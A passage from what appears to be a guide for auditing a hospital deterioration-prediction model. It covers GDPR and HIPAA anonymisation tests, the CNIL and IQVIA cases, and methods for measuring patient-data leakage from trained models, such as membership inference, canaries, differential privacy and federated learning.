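GDPR has no list of identifiers. Its test, set out in Recital 26, covers the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, directly or indirectly. The most detailed guidance is the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which updates an opinion from 2014. The public consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). An organisation that properly assessed its data under the 2014 opinion need not start again, though the EDPB advises periodic reviews.

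Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. The assessment has to consider cost, time and current technology, as well as the data, the context, other available information and reasonably foreseeable technical developments. It may also have to cover people who should not have the data, such as a dishonest employee or a hacker.

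Suppliers often point out that their contract forbids re-identification. In an Expert Determination, the expert may take this into account. The EDPB accepts such a promise only as an addition to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore a contract. It also warns against relying on a data holder's lack of motive to re-identify people, which is hard to prove and can change.

The draft gives three criteria for testing a dataset:

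- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about one person. General lessons do not count, so learning from the file that a rising potassium level often precedes a collapse does not breach this criterion.

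Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. If the data fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further and show why the failure does not make anyone identifiable. If even one person remains identifiable, GDPR applies to the whole dataset unless the organisation handles the identifiable and anonymous parts separately.

Anonymising records is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for it. The hospital should also keep the results of its anonymity tests. An auditor who receives a dataset labelled "anonymous" with no record of testing has grounds to doubt the label.

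### Personal data for one holder and not another

The Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their data with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) upheld their complaints, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision.

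The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set the earlier judgment aside but agreed with part of it. Replacing names with codes can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient. But the controller's duty to inform people arises when it collects the data, and the SRB knew who everyone was at that point. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case fell under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the ruling to GDPR.

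For the deterioration model, suppose the German hospital replaced patients' names with codes, kept the key and sent the records to the supplier. The data remain personal for the hospital, which must tell patients about the supplier. Under the EDPB's draft, a processor's data are personal whenever they are personal for the controller, so a supplier that works on the hospital's instructions cannot rely on the ruling. A supplier that trains its own product may argue that it cannot identify anyone, but it would have to explain why it could not match the coded records to the named patients in its live feed, some of whom will have been in the hospital before. The argument fails if the supplier is reasonably likely to pass the records to someone who could identify the patients.

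The Council of the EU wants to write something similar into GDPR. According to Cornelißen, the Council's October 2026 position adds an Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party who cannot identify the people concerned. Passing the data to someone who can identify them would again count as processing personal data, and processors would always remain subject to GDPR. An earlier Council working paper had placed provisions on pseudonymisation in an Article 29a, which would have moved parts of the recitals, including the test of reasonably likely means, into the binding text.

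Article 25a is still a proposal. It would leave the practical details to the EDPB, which was still working on its pseudonymisation guidelines in February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation*, 2026).

### Cegedim Santé and IQVIA

France's regulator, the CNIL, has twice rejected the claim that a large collection of medical records was anonymous. CNIL's *Health data* (2024) describes its €800,000 fine on Cegedim Santé. About 25,000 medical practices use the company's software to manage appointments, patient files and prescriptions. Some of the doctors joined an "observatory", and the company's customers used data from these doctors' records for research and statistics. The company had not obtained the authorisation that French law requires for this use of personal health data.

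The records had no names but included year of birth, sex, occupational category, height, weight, allergies, medical history, diagnoses, prescriptions, sick leave and test results. Each patient of a given doctor also had a unique code that linked their visits. The CNIL concluded that someone could isolate a patient in the database, follow that patient's care over time and combine the result with other data. The records were therefore pseudonymised. The fine also covered a separate breach, in which the software automatically collected patients' reimbursement histories whenever a doctor looked at them. The company disputes the decision, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Sanction de 800 000 euros décidée par la Cnil*.

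In May 2026 the CNIL fined the French subsidiary of IQVIA, a health data company, €5 million. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) explains that IQVIA ran two databases holding data on tens of millions of people, supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors. Most of the breaches concerned the conditions under which the CNIL had authorised the databases. IQVIA cited *EDPS v SRB* to argue that its data were anonymous and that data protection law did not apply. The CNIL disagreed, again because of the unique patient codes and the amount of detail.

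According to Stephenson Harwood's *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French Data Protection Authority* (2026), the CNIL showed in its decision that someone could identify a patient with a rare disease within minutes from public social media posts. The CNIL also distinguished IQVIA from Deloitte, which had only received coded comments, because IQVIA controlled the whole chain from collection in the pharmacy to storage. A supplier that tells a hospital which variables to extract and how to code them is in a similar position to IQVIA.

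The law firm criticises the CNIL for not assessing how likely anyone was to use these methods. The criticism is fair in principle, since the legal test concerns means that are reasonably likely to be used. But likelihood depends largely on effort, and a search that takes minutes requires very little. Other regulators may be taking the same approach as the CNIL. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined IQVIA €7 million over data wrongly described as anonymous.

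### Group size

The simplest test is to count how many patients share the details an outsider might know. If *k* patients have the same age, sex and region, someone who knows those three facts about a patient in the file has a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right record. The table shows six admissions from one region, with ages grouped into ten-year bands.

| Admission | Age | Sex | Age band | Diagnosis | *k* | Risk (1/*k*) |
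|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | F | 60–69 | Sepsis | 3 | 33% |
| B | 64 | F | 60–69 | Heart failure | 3 | 33% |
| C | 67 | F | 60–69 | Pneumonia | 3 | 33% |
| D | 71 | M | 70–79 | Sepsis | 2 | 50% |
| E | 78 | M | 70–79 | Sepsis | 2 | 50% |
| F | 83 | F | 80–89 | Stroke | 1 | 100% |

With exact ages, every patient would be unique and every risk would be 100%. The bands reduce the average risk to 50%, which is the number of groups divided by the number of admissions. Admission F's risk is still 100%, but the average does not show this, so the auditor should also ask for the size of the smallest group. If the supplier deletes admission F, the smallest group has two patients and the highest risk falls to 50%.

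The *k* records in each group must come from different people. If admissions B and C belong to the same woman, who came back three years later, her group has only two patients and the risk is 50%. A supplier that counts admissions instead of patients will report a *k* that is too high.

A larger group does not always protect the patients in it. If a file contains two men in their seventies and both had sepsis, a neighbour who knows that one of them is in the file learns his diagnosis without having to work out which record is his. The EDPB's No Inference criterion covers this case. The auditor can find such groups by checking whether all or nearly all patients in a group share a diagnosis or outcome.

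The risk of 1/*k* assumes that the outsider knows the patient is in the file. HHS gives the example of a file with one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. Someone who did not know which of them had been in the hospital would have a one in five chance of naming him. If nobody knows how many such men live there, a cautious expert treats the record as unique.

A computer can run this count on all 400,000 admissions, but choosing which variables to include is harder. Ten variables with ten equally common and independent values have 10 billion possible combinations, so with all 320 variables almost every patient will be unique. Experts applying HIPAA can often leave out laboratory results, because few outsiders have another copy to compare them with. Under the EDPB's draft, the same file fails the No Record Isolation criterion at once, and the organisation must explain why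 nobody could use those unique records to identify a patient.

### Linkage attempts

In a linkage test, the auditor tries to identify the patients in the records. The auditor picks records that stand out, such as those with rare diagnoses or very long stays, and searches news reports, obituaries and social media for matching patients. It also helps to start with a publicly reported illness and look for it in the file. Someone at the hospital who holds the key linking records to patients then checks each match.

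This last step matters because many apparent matches are wrong. In 2011 Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky described an attempt made for the US government to identify patients in about 15,000 hospital records that met HIPAA's de-identification standard. The team compared the records with commercially available data on named people and confirmed only two matches. The result is reassuring for Safe Harbor, but it is old, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make such searches faster and cheaper. The study also tested many ordinary patients, whereas the CNIL chose one with a rare disease. Because GDPR applies to a whole dataset if one person in it is identifiable, the auditor of the German records should begin with the unusual patients.

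A failed re-identification attempt shows only that the auditor could not identify anyone with the sources and time available. The report should state how many hours the auditor spent and which sources they searched. The auditor also needs the hospitals' written permission before trying, because a successful match turns a de-identified record back into PHI.

### Nursing notes

Suppliers usually clean free text with software that deletes or replaces names, dates and other identifiers. If each of the 400,000 admissions has ten notes, and each note contains two identifiers, the software has to find 8 million identifiers. If it catches 99.5% of them, it leaves 40,000 in the notes.

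If the misses are spread at random, about 9.5% of admissions with 20 identifiers (1 − 0.995^20) would have at least one left, or about 38,000 admissions. In practice, the misses tend to cluster, because software that does not recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it in every note about that patient. This clustering means that fewer patients are affected, but each is easier to identify.

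The auditor should check that the 99.5% figure is recall, the share of real identifiers that the software caught. Suppliers sometimes report accuracy over all words instead, which means little. In a 200-word note with two one-word identifiers, software that removes nothing is 99% accurate. Precision, the share of removed words that were identifiers, matters to the model's developers because software can mistake "Parkinson" for a surname and delete a diagnosis.

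To measure recall, two people who have not seen the software's output mark every identifier in a random sample of the original notes. The auditor then counts how many of these the software removed. A sample of 100 admissions would contain about 2,000 identifiers, and ten misses would give a recall of 99.5%. With so few misses, the estimate is imprecise. The full set could plausibly still contain anywhere from 19,000 to 74,000 identifiers, and clustering widens that range further.

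The auditor should measure recall separately for each hospital and each type of identifier, because software developed on American notes may miss German names and addresses, and missing a surname is more serious than missing a date. Safe Harbor sets no acceptable error rate, so a supplier that knows it has left thousands of identifiers in the notes cannot claim to have met the standard. It would need an expert to determine that the remaining risk is very small, or would have to leave the notes out of the training data.

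### Medical images

Many clinical models use images, although the deterioration model does not. Hospitals store most scans in a format called DICOM, in which each file has a header with fields for the patient's name, birth date and record number. Manufacturers can add their own fields, which de-identification software may not recognise, so the auditor lists every field in every file and searches the contents for known names and record numbers. Some machines, particularly ultrasound scanners, also print the patient's name on the image itself, so the auditor needs to run text recognition on the images too.

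Head scans can identify a patient even with no text attached, because software can reconstruct a face from them. In 2019 a Mayo Clinic team led by Christopher Schwarz tested this on MRI scans of 84 volunteers. The researchers reconstructed the volunteers' faces from the scans and used commercial face-recognition software to match them to photographs. The software's first choice was correct for 70 of the 84. It had only 84 people to choose from, so finding someone among millions would be harder, but an employer or a relative may need to check only a few faces.

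Safe Harbor's list of identifiers includes images comparable to full-face photographs, and a face reconstructed from a head scan arguably qualifies. Developers can use "defacing" software to remove the face from a scan while keeping the brain. The software sometimes leaves part of the face, so the auditor should reconstruct a sample of the defaced scans and check for remaining features.

### A dataset that passes Safe Harbor and fails GDPR

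Suppose the supplier prepares a new version of its training file by running the same program on the American and German admissions. The program deletes the nursing notes, ZIP codes and postcodes. It replaces dates with the year and the number of hours since admission, puts patients aged 90 or older in one group, and gives each patient a random code so that the model can learn from repeated stays. The auditor finds none of the 18 identifiers, and neither hospital knows of any patient who could be recognised from the file. The American records meet Safe Harbor, and the supplier describes the whole file as "de-identified and anonymous".

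The auditor then tries a linkage test on the German records. Eleven patients in the file have the same rare metabolic disease. One of them, a 34-year-old woman, has written publicly about her three hospital stays in 2021, including one of 19 days that ended in intensive care. Only one patient code in the file matches that history. Anyone who has the file and reads her posts can find her record in minutes and see every laboratory result from all three stays, including those she never made public.

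Her diagnosis, age and lengths of stay are not on HIPAA's list of identifiers. The diagnosis is not unique to her, so the list's last item does not cover it either, and Safe Harbor does not require the hospital to search for combinations that might reveal someone. Under GDPR, the organisation must consider what others could reasonably do with the file, and here a short search was enough to identify her. Because one patient is identifiable, the supplier must treat all 100,000 German admissions as personal data unless it separates hers from the rest and can show that the others are anonymous.

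The auditor should name the duties that the German hospital neglected because of the label. If the hospital recorded no Article 9 exception for the transfer and did not tell patients about the supplier, those are two findings. The supplier could remove the codes that connect a patient's stays, group the lengths of stay into bands, delete the rare diagnoses and test the file again. If the model then predicts too poorly to be useful, the supplier and the hospital will have to treat the records as personal data and comply with GDPR.

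## Testing whether the trained model still reveals patient data

A supplier whose training file turns out to contain personal data may offer to delete the file and keep only the model. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the data the model has retained, which an auditor can test.

### Why a model retains records

During training, thousands of similar patients change a model's parameters in much the same way, so leaving one of them out would make very little difference. If only one patient has a particular combination of diagnosis and test results, the training algorithm can reduce the error on that record only by fitting some of the parameters to that patient, which researchers call memorisation. Memorisation can improve the model, since a future patient may resemble the unusual one. But it also makes the model slightly more confident about that patient than it would otherwise have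 been, and an outsider can look for this extra confidence.

Larger models can store more of these details. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained models of increasing size on the same skin images and counted the patients whose presence in the training data an attacker could detect almost perfectly. They found none with the smallest model, one in 10,000 with a larger one, and one in 1,000 with a third, still larger model. When they trained the third model on higher-resolution images, the figure rose to one in ten, so the risk depends on the detail in the data as well as the size of the model.

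Repeated training on the same records also increases memorisation. Developers usually stop training when the model's error on unseen records starts to rise, a sign that it is fitting the training records too closely (overfitting), but this does not prevent memorisation. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model had begun to memorise hospital records substantially by its third or fourth pass through them, while its error on other records kept falling until the seventh.

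A model that generates text can reveal more than one that returns a number, because it may print what it has memorised. The review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that language models memorise rare and unique sequences much more often than common text. The deterioration model reads nursing notes but returns only a score, so it cannot print sentences from them. It could if the supplier added a written explanation to each alert.

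### When GDPR treats a model as anonymous

Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, a model is not necessarily anonymous just because it contains only numbers. A regulator can accept that a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could either extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. As with datasets, the assessment covers all means reasonably likely to be used. A model designed to supply information about the people it was trained on, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

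The conditions apply to every person, so a supplier cannot meet them with a good average result. It also cannot rely only on a restricted interface, because the assessment has to consider direct access to the model file and unintended disclosure. A regulator may still accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anybody can download.

The EDPB would ideally expect the controller's file to include:

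- the DPIA, or the decision that none was necessary
- any advice from the data protection officer
- the measures taken during design to make people harder to identify, and the threats the designers had in mind
- the measures taken at later stages of the model's life
- evidence that the model resists attacks, including the ratio of training data to parameters, who ran which tests, when and how, and the results
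- the documents given to organisations that deploy the model, including any remaining risks

Passing a test shows only that the model resists the kind of attack tested. If the controller's documentation does not show that it took effective measures to anonymize the model, a regulator may conclude that it has breached GDPR's accountability principle. An auditor can therefore record a finding against a controller that calls its model anonymous without evidence, even if nobody has extracted a patient record from it.

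### Model weights under HIPAA

HIPAA has no comparable guidance on a model's weights (its parameters). Its definition of PHI covers information in any form or medium, so a file of numbers can qualify. The information must relate to a person's health, care or payment for care, and must either identify the person or give a reasonable basis to believe that it could be used to identify them. Weights would therefore seem to be PHI if someone could recover a named patient's diagnosis from them, but not if they reveal nothing about any individual patient.

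HHS came closest to addressing the question in its January 2025 proposal to amend the Security Rule. According to Frost Brown Todd's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance*, the proposal addresses electronic PHI in training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a regulated organisation maintains. LexBlog's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* (2025) describes this as clarifying what the Security Rule governs. The proposal does not explain how to determine whether a model contains PHI.

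If the weights contain PHI, the supplier needs permission to give the model to another hospital and must, if feasible, return or destroy it when the contract ends. One reasonable way to decide whether they do is to ask an expert to apply the "very small" risk standard from Expert Determination to the model file, although HHS has not endorsed this. Safe Harbor is a poor fit because a model has no name or date fields to delete.

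A supplier that trained only on properly de-identified records is in a stronger position, because anything the model reproduces should be de-identified too. However, the training records may still have contained identifiers that the de-identification software missed. A 2026 review, *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, warns that a generative model can reproduce de-identified records and that de-identification carries no formal guarantee.

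### Membership inference

In a membership inference test, someone who already has a patient's record tries to tell from the model's output whether that record was in the training data. Success reveals only that the patient was included. For the deterioration model, this means the patient was once admitted to one of the hospitals, but for a model trained only on cancer patients, it would mean the patient has had cancer.

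The most widely used strong version is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. The tester:

1. draws members from the training file, and non-members from admissions that the developers set aside at random
2. gives each record to the model and notes the probability it assigns to the true outcome
3. trains many reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without it
4. checks which of these two groups the real model's output resembles more
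5. flags the record as a member if the resemblance to the first group passes a threshold fixed in advance

The non-members must come from the same hospitals and years as the members. Otherwise the tester may be detecting some other difference between the groups, such as a new laboratory analyser, rather than whether a record was used in training.

To compare the groups, the tester converts each probability *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives values that roughly follow a bell curve. Suppose that reference models trained on one woman's record average 3.0 on this scale, models trained without it average 1.0, and the standard deviation is 0.8 in both groups. The chance that a random model from the first group gives a higher value than one from the second is

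Φ((3.0 − 1.0) / √(0.8² + 0.8²)) = 96%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This figure is the AUC of the attack on her record, with 50% meaning a coin toss and 100% perfect detection. For a more typical patient, with averages of 1.1 and 1.0, it is 54%.

#### Reading the result

Test reports often give a single AUC for all patients, which can hide a small group whose presence in the training data is easy to detect. A better measure is the true-positive rate (the share of patients in the training data that the test flags) at a fixed low false-positive rate (the share of other patients that it flags by mistake), say 0.1%.

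Suppose the test flags 2% of the people whose records were in the training data and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The probability that a flagged person's records were in the training data depends on how many of the people tested had records there. The table assumes 100,000 people are tested.

| Share in the training data | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person was a member |
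|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 99 | 17% |

Researchers usually test equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. An employer checking job applicants would face a mix closer to the second row.

Measuring a low false-positive rate also requires a large sample. With 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% is one person. Even with 10,000, ten false positives are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

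#### Results on clinical models

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested whether they could identify the training data of Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patient records. They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that it had not seen. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected 1.46% of the training pairs, or 1.59% when they paraphrased the questions and answers. Without paraphrasing, about 59% of the pairs they flagged were therefore training pairs, compared with 50% of all the pairs tested.

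Results vary widely between medical datasets. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) compares attacks on small language models fine-tuned on two sets of medical text. At the same false-positive rate, none of the established attacks it lists detected more than 5% of the training examples in one set, but the best detected 41% in the other. An auditor should therefore not accept a result from another dataset as evidence about the supplier's model.

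Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to each patient separately. For each of seven clinical datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, then compared the models trained with a given record to those trained without it. They scored each patient by their most detectable record, since detecting one is enough to show that the patient was in the training data. Average detection was close to guessing, but in every dataset they found a small group of patients whom an attacker could detect very reliably.

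One of the seven, a dataset of 418,007 emergency department records, is quite close to the deterioration model. The models predicted hospital admission from 64 variables. Patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common among the most detectable 1% of records than in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31% more common, and cancer patients 18%. Some patients remained easy to detect when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

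The researchers estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor. This kind of test is therefore practical for models that train quickly, as most models of structured records do, but retraining a large language model 200 times would take too much computing time.

### Planted marker records

Comparable non-members can be hard to find, and a supplier may have deleted the training file. The auditor avoids both problems if they can plant marker records, which security researchers call canaries, before the next training run. The auditor invents records for 2,000 patients and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training file. After training, the auditor runs the membership test on all 2,000. Because the coin toss alone decides which records go into training, a consistent difference in test results between the two groups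 must come from memorisation.

For a model that generates text, a marker can be a sentence with an invented surname and a random nine-digit number. The auditor then compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to a million other random numbers. If the planted number has the highest probability, the model has memorised it.

The invented patient records used as markers should resemble the unusual patients who are most at risk, because a model may retain nothing from a thousand ordinary records. It is safer to add the markers only to the training data for a separate copy of the model, so that they do not affect patient care. The test result applies to that copy and to versions trained in the same way, but it is weak evidence about a model trained three years ago with other settings.

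Testers can also use known cases of memorisation to check the test itself. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of its tests found the memorised samples in a synthetic dataset. If a tester reports no leakage, the auditor should ask for a similar check.

### Prompting for known training text

For a model that generates text, the tester can supply the beginning of a note from its training data and check whether the model reproduces the rest. A common measure is the share of answers that contain at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the original note.

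Li and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to suggest diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale New Haven Health. Given the first 50 tokens of a record, one model reproduced a 30-token run in 2.3% of its answers. Given 500 tokens, it did so in 28%. Before this training, the same model's rates were 0% and 7%. Since it had presumably never seen the records, the 7% probably reflects standard phrases that appear in many hospital notes. An auditor therefore needs to run the same test on a model that was not trained on the records, and should not count text already in the prompt.

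The trained model also reproduced 3,192 items that the researchers classed as PHI: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of these are less serious than the total suggests, because HIPAA's list of identifiers doesn't include ages under 90 or doctors' names, and the example given for a name is the doctor who signed a report. The researchers had also deliberately left the identifiers in the training records. But when they read a random sample of 200 answers that overlapped meaningfully with the originals, they found 30 identifiers their software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use.

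#### Memorisation or medical inference

A model can guess correctly about a patient without having memorised the record. Tonekaboni and colleagues examined this with EHRMamba2, a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many tasks) trained on coded hospital records from the public MIMIC-IV dataset. The model continues a patient's history by generating further diagnoses, tests and treatments. The researchers removed all codes directly related to a sensitive condition from each history and counted how often the model still generated that condition.

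Given only a patient's age, the model never passed the threshold of predicting a sensitive diagnosis in 30% of the generated histories. Given 50 codes, it passed the threshold for 202 patients in the mental health category and was right about 72% of them. Some such predictions were medically reasonable. For example, one patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, which made HIV more likely. The model also generated alcohol abuse in 31% of histories for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department after falls, although there was no obvious clue.

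The researchers then changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model has probably tied it to one person. In the two cases they show, the prediction held for people of similar age, which suggests a general pattern. They also ran a membership test on 10,000 samples and found no significant difference between samples that were in the training data and those that were not. This result is an average, so it does not rule out that a few patients are exposed.

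It would also help to run the same prompts for patients who were never in the training data. If the model guesses their diagnoses equally well, memorisation probably doesn't explain its correct guesses for patients who were in the training data.

### Whether published tests overstate the risk

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that researchers have overstated how well LiRA works. Many tested it on overfitted models, set the threshold using the membership labels they were trying to infer, and assumed that half of the candidate records were members, meaning that they were in the training data. When Jebreel and colleagues corrected these faults, the attack became much weaker, and its positive results were often unreliable if members made up 10% or less of the candidates. The records flagged at very low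 false-positive rates also changed considerably from one training run to the next.

They used everyday images, traffic signs and shopping records, so the size of the effect may differ for hospital data. Knolle and colleagues also took precautions against overfitting and still found highly exposed patients. The point about the share of members holds for any dataset, so an auditor should state the share assumed in the test. Because the results are unstable, a single run is not a good basis for calling a patient exposed.

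Tests that use no reference models probably understate the risk. Nemecek and colleagues used none, and *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) shows that stronger attacks, which do use them, can succeed on language models. Low measured risk may also mean that the model has learned very little. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, a 2026 comparison, found this with some models of genetic data, so auditors should always report the model's accuracy alongside a privacy result.

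For GDPR, the evidence on individual patients deserves more weight, because the EDPB's conditions apply to every person in the training data. The objections matter more under HIPAA's Expert Determination, where the expert considers what an anticipated recipient could realistically do. For both, an auditor can start with a simple check that compares the model's average error on training records with its average error on unseen ones, since Jebreel and colleagues found that a large gap is associated with successful attacks. A small gap does not show that the model is safe, because an average can hide individual records that remain vulnerable.

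### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits leaks during training, whereas the tests above look for them afterward. Usually, the training program caps how far each record can move the parameters at each step, then adds random noise. This mathematically limits how much any attack, including one not yet invented, can learn from a record's inclusion in the training data.

Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *O*,

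Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ

A smaller ε, often called the privacy budget, means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, normally no more than one divided by the number of records. Now let *O* be all the models that would lead an attacker to flag a certain patient. If *D* contains the patient's record and *D′* does not, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

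true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Most members an attack can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

At ε = 1, the 2% detection rate in the earlier example would be impossible. An attacker who initially saw a 1% chance that someone was in the data could not raise that estimate above about 2.7%. At ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298% on the detection rate, and even a stricter calculation from the same definition allows an attacker to detect 99.97% of members. The noise the developer used may justify a much lower limit, so the auditor should ask for the full privacy calculation as well as ε.

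The limit also depends on whether ε applies to a record or a patient. If each admission is protected at ε = 1, a patient with three admissions is protected only at ε = 3, and the limit rises from 0.27% to about 2%. Knolle and colleagues saw this effect at ε = 1, where some patients were easier to detect than the guarantee for a single record would allow.

#### The cost in accuracy

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies. The table gives some of their results, with ε in brackets. AUC here measures how well the medical model separates patients with different outcomes.

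| Data and measure | No differential privacy | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 90% | 84% (0.5) | 87% (7.9) |
| Abdominal CT, AUC | 99.7% | 92% (0.5) | 99.3% (8) |
| Brain MRI, accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (1) | 90% (10) |
| Skin images, accuracy | 69% | 43% (3) | 61% (10) |
| Tabular data, AUC | 98% | 70% (1) | 92% (10) |

The loss of accuracy from differential privacy varies. In one study of chest X-rays from several hospitals, a privacy budget (ε) of about 1 made almost no difference to accuracy. In general, though, models stay accurate at budgets near 10, where ε alone guarantees almost no privacy. Several studies also found that differential privacy widened the performance gaps between patient groups, but most studies did not check for this. For a model that predicts patient deterioration, lower accuracy means missed emergencies or more false alarms, so a hospital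 cannot simply choose the smallest ε.

Neither HIPAA nor GDPR sets a value for the privacy budget, ε. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, a study of medical imaging, describes the choice as a matter of policy. An auditor can check that the organisation chose its budget deliberately by asking for the model's accuracy at several budgets and the reason for the one it picked. A statement that the organisation used differential privacy is weak evidence unless it specifies ε, δ and the unit of protection.

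### Federated learning

Suppliers that use federated learning sometimes say that patient data never leave the hospital. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own servers and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them and sends back an improved model. This process repeats. The original records stay in the hospital, which avoids the risk of keeping a large central copy.

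*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, the 2025 preprint of the same review, explains that the changes hospitals send to the server are computed directly from patient records and can reveal private information to someone who analyses them. The risk tends to be greater when a hospital computes a change from only a few patients. Hospitals can add noise to their changes before sending them, or encrypt them so that the server sees only the total. With only two hospitals, encryption does not hide their changes from each other, because each can subtract its own from the total to obtain the other's.

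Federated learning also does not protect the finished model. Knolle and colleagues point out that their attacks need only the model's predictions, so it doesn't matter where it was trained. The auditor should run the same tests as on any other model and ask who can see each hospital's changes, how many patients contribute to each one, and whether anyone adds noise. If the German hospital sends changes that could reveal a patient, it is still sending personal data to the United States.

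### Testing the deterioration model

Suppose the supplier says that its original model, trained with the nursing notes, is anonymous, based on one membership test with an AUC of 52% across all patients. The auditor asks the supplier to train 200 copies on random halves of the patients, keeping each patient's admissions together. Forty German patients, including the woman with the rare metabolic disease, score above 95%, and the same forty do so again when the supplier repeats the exercise with new random halves.

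The copies show how this training method treats her record, but they are not the model used on the wards, and they do not prove that anyone could extract her potassium results. However, the controller has to show that the likelihood of obtaining personal data is insignificant for every patient, and an average of 52% does not show this. The auditor records a finding under Article 5(2) against whichever organisation is the controller for the training, and advises the German hospital to treat the model file as personal data. The supplier could retrain with differential privacy or without the most exposed records, then repeat the test.

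The test also exposes 90 American patients. This alone does not support a HIPAA finding, because HHS has not said that a detectable membership signal turns weights into PHI. The auditor reports the exposure as a risk and recommends that the US hospital group's contract state what happens to the model when the contract ends. The supplier may later add written explanations. If one of them shows a nurse at another hospital the surname and diagnosis of a patient from the training data, the auditor can report an impermissible disclosure without deciding whether the weights are PHI.

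## Checking that the system uses no more data than it needs

HIPAA and GDPR both require organisations to limit the data they use, even when they have a legal ground for using patient records. Limiting data also reduces the leaks that membership tests detect, because a model cannot memorise a detail it was never given. An auditor can test much of an organisation's compliance with this requirement by experiment.

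### HIPAA's minimum necessary rule

Section 164.502(b) requires covered entities and business associates to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary when they use it, disclose it or request it from another organisation that HIPAA covers.

Under section 164.514(d), a hospital must identify which groups of staff need PHI for their jobs, what kinds they need and under what conditions. It must have a standing procedure that limits the data in routine disclosures, and it must review any other disclosure individually against written criteria. It may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified needing all of it.

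The daily feed to the supplier of the deterioration model is a routine disclosure, so the auditor asks for the procedure and checks that it limits the fields sent. The export of 300,000 American admissions happened once, so it needed its own review. The auditor also compares the hospital's and supplier's access policies with their user accounts. If the supplier's policy lets two support engineers open live data after a fault report, but 31 people have working accounts, the auditor has the evidence for a finding.

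The minimum necessary rule applies to live scoring, although suppliers sometimes argue that scoring is exempt because it is treatment. The treatment exception covers only disclosures to a health care provider for treatment and requests by a provider for treatment. A cardiologist at another hospital can therefore ask for a patient's whole chart. The exception does not cover uses, so a hospital's own staff remain subject to role-based limits even while treating patients, though the hospital can give nurses wide access if their work requires it. The exception also does not cover the data feed to the supplier, because the supplier is not a health care provider.

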